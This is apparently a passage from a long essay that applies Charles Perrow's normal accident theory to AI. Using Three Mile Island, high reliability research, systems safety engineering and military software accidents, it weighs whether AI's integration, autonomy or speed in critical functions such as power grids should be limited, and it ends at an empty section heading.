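# Restricting Where AI Is Used, and How Autonomously and Fast It Acts, to Prevent Normal Accidents

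## Normal accident theory and the case for restricting AI

Normal accident theory explains why some technological systems have serious accidents even when competent people design and run them. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). A normal accident, or system accident, happens when several small failures interact in a way that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the theory to argue for limits on AI in critical functions, which are services such as power, water, payments or nuclear command whose interruption would quickly endanger many lives or disable other services. They would keep AI out of some of these functions, or let it act there only slowly and with human approval.

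### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators draw heat from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor core keeps producing heat for days after a shutdown, and something has to carry that heat away. Piccard (2011), in a *Book Review* of Perrow's work for a university course, traces the stoppage to a leak of perhaps a cup of water, which probably set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their flow. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the operators that the valves were closed.

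Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. No instrument measured the water level over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so such an instrument had seemed unnecessary. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above its water. That level was high, so they thought water covered the core.

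Emergency pumps had automatically begun injecting water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion a shock in the pipes can break them. So they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, and the core overheated. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone. More than 100 alarms had gone off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Over half the core melted, but little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray.

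In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have easily handled any one of them.

The combination of failures at Three Mile Island may have been foreseeable. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency injection of cooling water. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the lesson on to the utilities. Perrow grants that the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he claims that even if it had, an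 accident would eventually have happened because of the kind of system a nuclear plant is.

### Complexity and coupling

Two properties define that kind of system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Its opposite is linearity. Tight coupling is dependence between parts with little slack or room for substitution, so that a failure in one quickly affects the next. Slack is spare time, stock or capacity that lets a system absorb a failure before it spreads. *Accidents, Normal* breaks both properties down into observable features.

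| Interactively complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts are far apart |
| Several parts share a connection, so one fault can disable them all (a common-mode failure) | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems stand apart |
| Few substitutions are possible | Substitution is easy |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls are numerous and affect one another | Controls are separate, with one purpose each |
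| Operators infer the system's state from indirect readings | Operators read the system's state directly |
| People understand the process only partly | People understand the process well |

| Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps have a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
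| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Buffers and backups often turn up by chance |
| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | People can improvise substitutes |

Three Mile Island had features from both tables. The operators had to infer the water level over the core from the level in a tank elsewhere in the circuit, and they could not pause the core's heating while they worked out what was wrong. Interactive complexity and tight coupling both come in degrees, and small differences matter. According to Piccard's summary, even the systems most prone to normal accidents may have 90 percent linear interactions, compared with 99 percent in safer systems.

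Perrow plots the two properties on a chart with four cells. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, the combination that produces normal accidents. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When part of it gives way, the damage spreads at once and may be impossible to stop, but everyone can understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

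Systems can also move around the chart. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when rules on separation and narrow air lanes put more room between aircraft. Perrow thinks almost all the systems that began in the dangerous cell have moved out of it.

### How often such accidents happen

Most accidents are component failure accidents, which follow a foreseeable path from the failure of one or more parts and which better maintenance or management could have prevented. The word "normal" in Perrow's term means that the possibility of an accident is inherent in the system, not that accidents are common. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants, which at the time filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow thought that a tenth of these described accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year across the industry.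 Nearly all of these were harmless to the public.

Catastrophes are rarer still, because they also require more bad luck. *Accidents, Normal* puts the death toll of the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, at between 4,000 and 10,000. Hundreds of plants with the same potential had operated for decades without a comparable accident. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but at Bhopal the wind carried a large volume of toxic gas to people who lived close by in flimsy housing and had no warning. When a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, exploded in 1974, few workers were on site because it was a Saturday.

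Perrow does not, however, count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as normal accidents. In each case, he writes, designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) also excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster and reserves the term for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful example under that strict definition.

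The point matters for policy based on the theory, because ordinary diligence could have prevented the deadliest disasters Perrow discusses. But he also says that complexity and coupling "aided" the Fukushima disaster without causing it. Carelessness is also more likely to lead to disaster in a system with both properties, so reducing them would help even if pure normal accidents turned out to be very rare.

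### The dilemma of control and Perrow's remedies

Managing these systems better is difficult because they need both central and local control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast in a fixed sequence and only people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to have both. At Three Mile Island, the rule against filling the pressurizer came from the center and was sound in the situations it was written for, but on the morning of the accident the operators needed to break it. High reliability theory, a rival school that studies hazardous organizations with good safety records, holds that training and a shared safety culture can reconcile the two demands.

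Extra safeguards do not guarantee safety either, because each one adds parts that can fail and interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. They agree with Perrow about redundancy (backup parts and duplicate safety devices) but call his overall conclusion too pessimistic, because engineers have other methods, many of which make a system simpler.

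Perrow proposes abandoning systems that could cause a catastrophe, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign usually reduces efficiency. He mentions Canadian reactors that were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but produced power far less efficiently. In his later work he favors modular designs, which divide a system into units so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. He would abandon dangerous systems that cannot be made modular.

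Charles Perrow argued that how far to restrict a technology depends on its potential for catastrophe and on what the alternatives cost. In 1984 he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerating and improving chemical plants and air traffic control. The last two also carry real dangers, but he thought doing without them would cost too much.

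### The argument applied to AI

In the safety chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report on AI systems that act for their users, Kenton, Krakovna, Rieser and colleagues (2024) briefly make the case for restricting AI. They cite a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas, who argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents, and infer that policy should address whatever raises the risk of such accidents. The measures they list include limiting AI's integration into societally important functions and restricting its autonomy or speed. They also list more interpretable models, clearer rules on where a system may operate, and better safety training for developers.

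Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have serious accidents that no amount of careful design can rule out.
2. Adding AI to a system makes it more complex, more tightly coupled, or both.
3. In critical functions, such accidents are unacceptable.
4. Limits on AI's integration, autonomy or speed reduce the danger, at a cost worth paying.

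The conclusion is that governments and operators should impose such limits on AI in critical functions.

The opening premise is stronger than necessary. The argument would still work if accidents stayed too frequent despite the safety efforts that real organizations make. Perrow's remarks on production pressure and neglected warnings give some reason to expect that they would.

The claim about AI's effect on complexity and coupling is harder to establish in general, so it has to be argued case by case. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that giving AI components a broader role makes a system less comprehensible and so leads to more normal accidents. But a program that picked out the two or three alarms that mattered at Three Mile Island would have made the plant easier to understand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's theory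 as a basis for studying such failures, but notes that applying it to a particular AI deployment requires describing the interactions involved.

Whether the risk is "unacceptable" depends on how much of it AI adds, weighed against the accidents AI prevents and its other benefits. Power grids had accidents long before AI, and nobody proposes to switch them off. Perrow weighed risks against benefits in the same way when he decided to tolerate chemical plants, so the third premise establishes little without the fourth.

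### Limits on integration, autonomy and speed

The three limits are easy to confuse, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a grid operator is considering an AI agent for its control room. When a power line fails and a neighboring line begins to overload, the agent would work out which switches to open to reroute the current.

A limit on integration determines whether the control room depends on the agent at all. The operator might keep the agent out of the room entirely, or use it only to study past events, so that its failures and wrong answers don't affect the grid. A limit on autonomy restricts what the agent may do without a person's prior approval. With a human in the loop, the agent recommends opening a switch and a staff member decides whether to open it. A limit on operating speed restricts how fast the agent acts compared with the time people need to notice and stop an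 error. The agent might be free to open switches by itself but have to wait five minutes between switches, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene.

Researchers are working on versions of this agent with very different degrees of autonomy. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model meant to assist operators and work alongside existing grid-analysis tools. It proposes switching actions in a restricted format that those tools can check. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) also covers decision support for control rooms. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents a group of agents that detect and correct grid problems autonomously, though as an exploration and not a finished product.

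Limiting an agent in one way may not limit it in the others. Staff who approve every switch may still come to depend on the agent's advice, and if they lose the skill to work without it, the agent is deeply integrated even though it has no autonomy. Requiring approval also slows the agent, but a speed limit still lets it choose its own actions.

These restrictions also act on different parts of Perrow's theory. Keeping the agent out removes a source of unplanned interactions. This is close to his remedy of abandoning a technology, but applies to only one use of it. Slowing the agent loosens the coupling by restoring slack. An approval rule puts a person between the agent and the equipment, and how much that helps depends on what the person can see. Three Mile Island is an awkward precedent for such a rule, because the automatic system responded correctly and trained people with misleading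 instruments overrode it.

Supporters of restriction may want only some of the three limits. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) warns that AI in critical infrastructure is often part of tightly coupled systems that are vulnerable to normal accidents. But it assumes AI will be used there, and examines how people should limit and supervise its autonomy.

None of this requires the AI to have harmful goals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of past disasters to AI, stresses that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. In the control room, the agent might open a switch exactly as its designers intended while an automatic protection device elsewhere on the grid responds to the same overload by disconnecting another line. Each action would be sensible alone, but together they could black out a city. Kenton and colleagues call such outcomes "structural risks", in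 which the AI does what its designers wanted in the narrow sense. They distinguish these from misuse and from accidents in which the AI departs from its designers' intentions. Proof that an AI system shared its operators' aims would therefore not refute the four premises.

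## Whether accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are unavoidable

The first premise of the case for restriction is that careful design cannot rule out serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. This could mean that some accident will happen eventually, that nobody can lower the rate of accidents, or that nobody can limit how bad the worst one will be.

The claim that an accident will happen eventually is the easiest to defend. *Accidents, Normal* bases it on the observation that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and over a long enough period an accident is almost certain. But the same is true of systems that aren't complex and tightly coupled, such as a bus company. Cutting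 the annual chance to 0.1 percent would reduce the figure for the century to under 10 percent, so whether anyone can lower the rate matters much more than whether an accident will happen eventually. A summary of Perrow's book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality is pessimistic about this, stating that in some settings a major accident becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety."

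### Organizations with good safety records

High reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied organizations that had done dangerous work for long periods with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, the managers of a utility grid, and firefighting teams.

The researchers credited these records to the way people worked. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists five habits that Weick and others identified: people worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from trouble, and defer to experience. The organizations also duplicate important jobs. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft.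 Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If authority can move to whoever is closest to the problem, an organization may be able to combine central and local control, which Perrow thought were hard to reconcile.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits explain the organizations' safety records. The researchers who studied these organizations picked them because they were safe, and did not check whether less safe ones had the same habits. Such case studies show that people can run some hazardous operations safely, and they suggest practices to try elsewhere, but they cannot show that the practices caused the safety.

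The organizations also differed from a nuclear plant. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors with ample space between aircraft, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and a co-author wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." Operators of an interactively complex system lack that knowledge by definition. Dulac and colleagues therefore think the safety of these simpler, loosely coupled systems supports Perrow's theory.

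The sailor's authority to stop a landing is safe for a similar reason. The sailor can use it only to call a landing off, which is almost always safe because the airspace around a carrier is usually empty. But at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Better evidence that an organization can nearly eliminate one kind of accident comes from the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which exists to keep submarines from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that in the program's 45 years the Navy had not lost a submarine to hull failure. But SUBSAFE covers a narrow hazard, preventing it seldom conflicts with the Navy's other goals, and the Navy has no competitors to undercut it, so a company with deadlines and rivals would find the program hard to copy.

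### Near misses in US nuclear forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in US nuclear forces. His main case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He considered nuclear forces a tough test for Perrow's theory but, contrary to his initial beliefs, found strong support for it.

A false alarm in 1979 shows how such near misses can arise. As Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station. The computers reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began measures to retaliate. That coincidence would have been hard to predict.

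Sagan also argued that redundant safety devices can themselves cause accidents, as the added zirconium did at the Fermi reactor. Redundancy also failed to protect the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets had a main seal and a backup. If each seal had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in 10,000 flights. But the failure of the main seal led to the failure of the backup, so the true risk was much higher than if the failures had been independent. The backup also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

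Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and that readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or strong defenses. The lack of a detonation doesn't settle which, because even if the chance of an accidental detonation were 2 percent each year, there would be about a 30 percent chance of having none in 60 years. The near misses help show how often small failures combine, but not how likely the remaining safeguards were to hold.

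### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues argue that both theories confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a factory can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning people who live nearby.

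The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows that an accident can happen without any part failing. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified. A backup computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines.

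Leveson and colleagues propose treating safety as a problem of control. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and work out which conditions the system must always satisfy. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open. The analysts then decide who or what will enforce each safety constraint, from an automatic switch to a regulator. They also check that each controller, human or automatic, gets accurate information about the system. The lander's software lacked such information and registered the craft as already on the ground.

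This method directly addresses Perrow's argument because designers don't need to foresee every combination of failures. A switch that cuts the power when the door opens works no matter why someone opened it. Similarly, Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. Designers must still recognize the dangerous conditions in advance and have a way to prevent them or limit the harm.

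Leveson's group has used it to analyze the space shuttle program, US missile defense and outpatient surgery. In a model of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, rushing development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers had to redo so much work. These applications show that the analysis is practical. To learn how much it reduces accidents, researchers would have to compare accident rates in organizations that use it with rates in similar ones that don't.

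*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, applies this approach to AI. It uses Leveson's four requirements for any controller: goals that include the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. One of Dobbe's examples is a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. They had used a risk-scoring system that relied on illegitimate data and took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family. More accurate scores would have reduced errors, but families also needed a fair way to challenge them.

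Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing its path. Dobbe says the manufacturer needed either to make the vision system detect such trucks or to allow its use only where its mistakes could not create a hazard. The second option would restrict where AI is used, though it comes from a theory that considers accidents preventable.

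Dobbe (2025) goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts surveyed general-purpose AI. Dobbe writes that in many safety-critical settings it may be more logical to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models, because of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility." Physical materials limit how complicated a machine can be, but software can become so complicated that nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case.

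But an unreliable model can still be part of a safe system. Dobbe cites AI weather forecasts in aviation, where airlines can correct errors with live measurements and pilots know how to handle sudden changes. So someone who rejects Perrow's pessimism can still favor restricting AI, but only where engineers cannot keep the model's errors from causing harm.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that Perrow's theory is much use for policy. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he objects that the theory's concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents it covers, and that it applies to very few accidents. He later questioned its original example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). The unheeded warning about the Davis-Besse plant is one reason to share that doubt.

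In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had accidents. If so, his chart cannot be used to predict accidents. The same difficulty arose at the end of 1999, when many people feared that computers would misread the year 2000. Perrow called the changeover "a kind of test of the robustness of societies." Little went wrong, but either loose coupling or good preparation could explain that.

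A proper test needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on the accident record. Frederick Wolf devised one for oil refineries. He treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. He calculated his index by multiplying the numbers of possible states of each quantity at each point. The result is the number of states the whole refinery could be in. Ten quantities with three possible states each would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. He classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch processes.

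Wolf applied these measures to 36 refineries that operated from 1992 to 1997. Sammarco (2005) reports in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* that the complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), a study of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, Wolf also found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = .01). He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

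These results support Perrow's view that complexity and coupling matter, but they also suggest that managers can lower the accident rate, since funding seems to affect it. They do not show that the releases were normal accidents, because a single worn-out valve can also cause a release. The index also rises steeply with the number of units, and a refinery with more units has more equipment that can leak, so part of the pattern may reflect size.

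Wolf's index applies only to refineries. Sammarco, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, looked for measures suited to computer systems. In an experiment, 32 people used simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. Five of 15 measures of the system's structure correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found it, and all three qualities declined as complexity rose. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity makes a system harder to understand, though the experiment did not measure accidents.

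### Accidents that begin in procurement

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes a different explanation for military accidents that involve software. Ding argues that researchers who use the two older theories focus on what happens after a system enters service and neglect earlier decisions by the officials who buy it and the contractors who build it. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which developers settle the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the product. Users give their views near the end, when changes are expensive.

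In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defense system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not prioritize it because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the cause of the accident was well understood.

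The downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is harder to classify. The American warship *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard, after the ship's crew reported that the plane was descending toward them. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly shown it climbing. But the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings during a battle. An engineer with combat experience had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements included only one meeting of a few hours.

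But Aegis may also have given the airliner a new tracking number and reused the old one for an American plane landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received information about the wrong aircraft. That looks like the kind of unforeseen interaction Perrow described. Ding replies that the developers should have addressed this risk, at least by having the system alert operators when a number changed.

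In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touch-screen controls had a backup mode that let people at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled what. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for human users. Crews surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding also traces a series of Patriot friendly-fire incidents in 2003 to poor communication between users and developers.

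For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US military planned and directed 2,627 flights. The Air Force used planning software that one of its units had developed in short cycles with regular advice from users. When the surge of flights overloaded the software, the developers made several fixes within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but it is a single case that lasted 17 days, and a software failure there would probably have done less harm than a mistaken missile launch.

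These cases are good evidence that better development could have prevented some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. They do not refute Perrow, since Ding accepts that poor procurement can be the reason militaries have such systems. Militaries also may not make the improvements, because established contractors profit from the old method and senior officials are used to it. Anyone deciding whether to put AI in a critical function should therefore consider how the organization is likely to buy and run it, as well as what an ideal organization could do.

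### Which claim the case for restriction needs

Evidence from submarines, refineries and military software suggests that people can often lower the accident rate, at least for particular kinds of accident. The case for restriction does not depend on denying this. If nobody could lower the rate, limits on AI's autonomy or speed would not lower it either, and the only remedy would be to abandon the system.

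The claim about the worst case matters more. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow describes the common belief that people can either prevent accidents or use safety systems to contain their effects. Containment is possible in some critical functions. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Supporters of restriction need to show that the possible harm would be very large, not necessarily unlimited, and that other safeguards could not reliably contain it.

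A large enough worst case can justify restriction even when accidents are rare. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people means an average of 100 deaths a year, the same as a yearly accident that kills 100. So the weaker form of the first premise, that real safety efforts leave too much risk, can hold even if accidents are rare.

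## Whether AI makes systems more complex and more tightly coupled

The second premise of the case for restriction is that adding AI to a system makes it more complex, more tightly coupled, or both. This is not true of every use of AI. For example, a program that corrects the spelling in a power company's letters does not change how the grid works. Supporters of restriction therefore need to show which uses have this effect, and how.

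### Maas's argument

Kenton and colleagues rely on the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for this premise. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) gave four reasons to expect normal accidents from AI: opacity, speed, conflicting goals and competition.

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Nobody can test such a system in every situation it will encounter. When it fails, operators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, a virus or an input designed to deceive it. They may also fail to recognize near misses, so they get few warnings before a serious accident. In financial trading, cyber defense and combat, AI systems can react to one another faster than people can intervene to stop errors, so a human on the loop may offer no protection.

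The other two reasons concern the people who build and run AI. Developers with a deadline may not report small anomalies, and companies may keep quiet about security incidents because the details would reveal how their systems work. Armed forces have to use unreliable data while their opponents try to fool them, and rivals racing each other may deploy systems they have barely tested. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but they don't show that AI makes a system more complex or more tightly coupled. They fit better under the first premise, as reasons to doubt that organizations will make the safety efforts they could.

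Maas allows two exceptions, the first for decisions that are slow or that do not lead directly to irreversible physical results. A program that advises judges on sentencing may be badly biased, but people carry out its recommendations at the pace of a court, which gives them time to find errors. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't reduce performance in such cases, because people were always part of the process. But extra time helps only if people use it, and in the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch officials had time and still made false accusations on a large scale.

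The second exception covers healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, where everyone involved wants the system to work safely and even competitors may share what they learn from failures. This exception complicates the case for restriction because it includes most critical functions. Maas warns that errors could do great harm once AI is part of major infrastructure, but his argument is strongest for weapons and cyber operations, where neither exception applies.

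Maas calls his remedies largely speculative. He would reduce coupling or opacity wherever possible, and limit a system's autonomy or speed when it operates outside the environment it was designed for. He would also have organizations share incident reports, use varied AI designs, and support research on safety and on AI that people can understand. He warns against relying only on a human in the loop, who may approve whatever the machine proposes and then take the blame.

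Maas's limit on autonomy and speed is narrower than the one Kenton and colleagues list. A grid agent working in the control room it was designed for could keep its full speed and autonomy. The limit would apply when, for example, a storm pushed the grid into a state unlike anything in the agent's training. Someone would have to notice that this had happened, which is difficult when the system is opaque.

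### Complexity inside a model and complexity around it

A system can contain an opaque model without being interactively complex. Perrow used the term to describe how the parts of a plant or an organization affect one another. The valves and pumps at Three Mile Island were simple devices, and the accident came from how they interacted. A language model may have billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but if it only drafts letters that a clerk reads before sending, the office works much as it did before.

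Some applications of Perrow's theory to AI blur this distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) support their claim that AI is highly complex by citing the language model GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, a figure that describes the inside of one component.

Their example of machine translation is more relevant. Older translation programs worked in stages, such as identifying the parts of speech and then translating each word, and developers could check the result of each stage before it went to the next. Newer programs do everything in a single neural network, which removes those checkpoints. People who use the translations now have fewer chances to catch an error before it affects something else.

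Complexity inside a component can also produce failures that appear only when the component is connected to the rest of the system. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called "bursting" in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which continually updated their own mathematical model of the equipment they controlled. During long stable periods, the readings varied too little to keep the model accurate, and it slowly drifted until the equipment began to oscillate. The oscillation produced better data, which the controller used to correct its model, and the equipment settled down. Designers could not have predicted this by studying the controller alone, because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment.

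A model's internal complexity therefore matters most when the model can act on other parts of the system in ways nobody planned for. The language model for power grids that proposes switching actions in a restricted format may be as opaque as any other, but it can affect the grid in only a few known ways, and other software checks each one. If it could run any command on the control room's computers, operators would have to worry about far more possible interactions.

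Internal complexity also matters when operators depend on a model to understand what is happening. Alan Chan, who applied normal accident theory to AI in 2021, points out that an AI component receives only the measurements its designers chose. According to Reason's *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, Chan argues that designers may learn that something was relevant only after an accident. At Three Mile Island, an AI system that relied on the plant's instruments would have had no more information about the water level over the core than the operators did, and they might have trusted its conclusion more than their own.

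AI can also make a system easier to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment with a simulated household robot, in which a second program explained in ordinary language why the robot had failed. Its explanations were about 90 percent accurate and helped inexperienced users correct the problem. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none, because it can lead people to look for the fault in the wrong place. Whether such a tool makes a control room safer depends on how often it is wrong during emergencies, when conditions least resemble its training data.

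### How tightly coupled AI has become

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues added AI to Perrow's chart. They judged it complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed the output of one AI model into another. They expected this to change, and thought a major accident would then happen sooner or later.

Bianchi and colleagues also added two factors to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Availability means AI is easy to obtain. Few organizations can build a nuclear reactor, but anyone with basic programming skills can build something on top of an existing AI model, so an accident could start almost anywhere. Incompleteness means AI works only up to a certain accuracy and often does badly on unfamiliar data. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 percent of the time. Both factors make the small failures that begin normal accidents more common,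 though neither makes a particular system more complex or more tightly coupled.

Bianchi and colleagues give an example of how coupling can arise. Children have used a voice assistant to order toys without their parents' knowledge. They could do this because the software that recognized their speech was connected to a parent's credit card. To reduce coupling in a self-driving car that takes spoken commands, the researchers suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation, which gives someone time to stop a mistake.

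Their reason for calling AI loosely coupled no longer holds. AI agents that plan, use software tools and act with little human direction are now common, and many read and build on one another's work. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe businesses that divide work among agents with different roles, permissions and information. These agents are more connected than the models of 2023, but they are tightly coupled only if they also have little time or slack. A company whose agents exchange files overnight can check them in the morning and have an employee do the work if an agent fails.

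According to Fortune (2025), Google researchers found that connecting more agents improves results only on some tasks. When steps had to be done in sequence, a single agent that could do the task correctly at least 45 percent of the time did better than a group. A fixed sequence is one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling. The study measured performance, not accidents, but it suggests that companies will sometimes have a commercial reason not to use groups of agents in such processes.

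Chan argues that AI tends to make the systems it is used in more complex and more tightly coupled. Reason gives the example of an AI system that manages a supply chain. If its only goal is to maximize output, it will not keep reserve stocks, because they cost money and add nothing to output on a normal day. The supply chain then has no slack in a crisis. Many supply chains failed in this way at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

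In this example, the tighter coupling comes from the goal the managers chose. Managers cut reserve stocks long before they had AI, and the same software would keep reserves if its goal included the cost of running out. After a failure, it could also find an alternative supplier that the company would not otherwise have found in time. Reason similarly argues that AI can provide alternative links between people in organizations and help decision makers find outside views. This is plausible, but Reason gives no example of an organization that AI has made safer in this way.

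Williams and Yampolskiy, following Perrow, write that decentralization loosens coupling but increases complexity. Suppose each district of a city has an AI agent that can disconnect its part of the grid and run it on local power. A failure in one district is then less likely to black out the others, but operators in the central control room may find the combined behavior of many independent agents hard to follow.

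### Experiments with groups of agents

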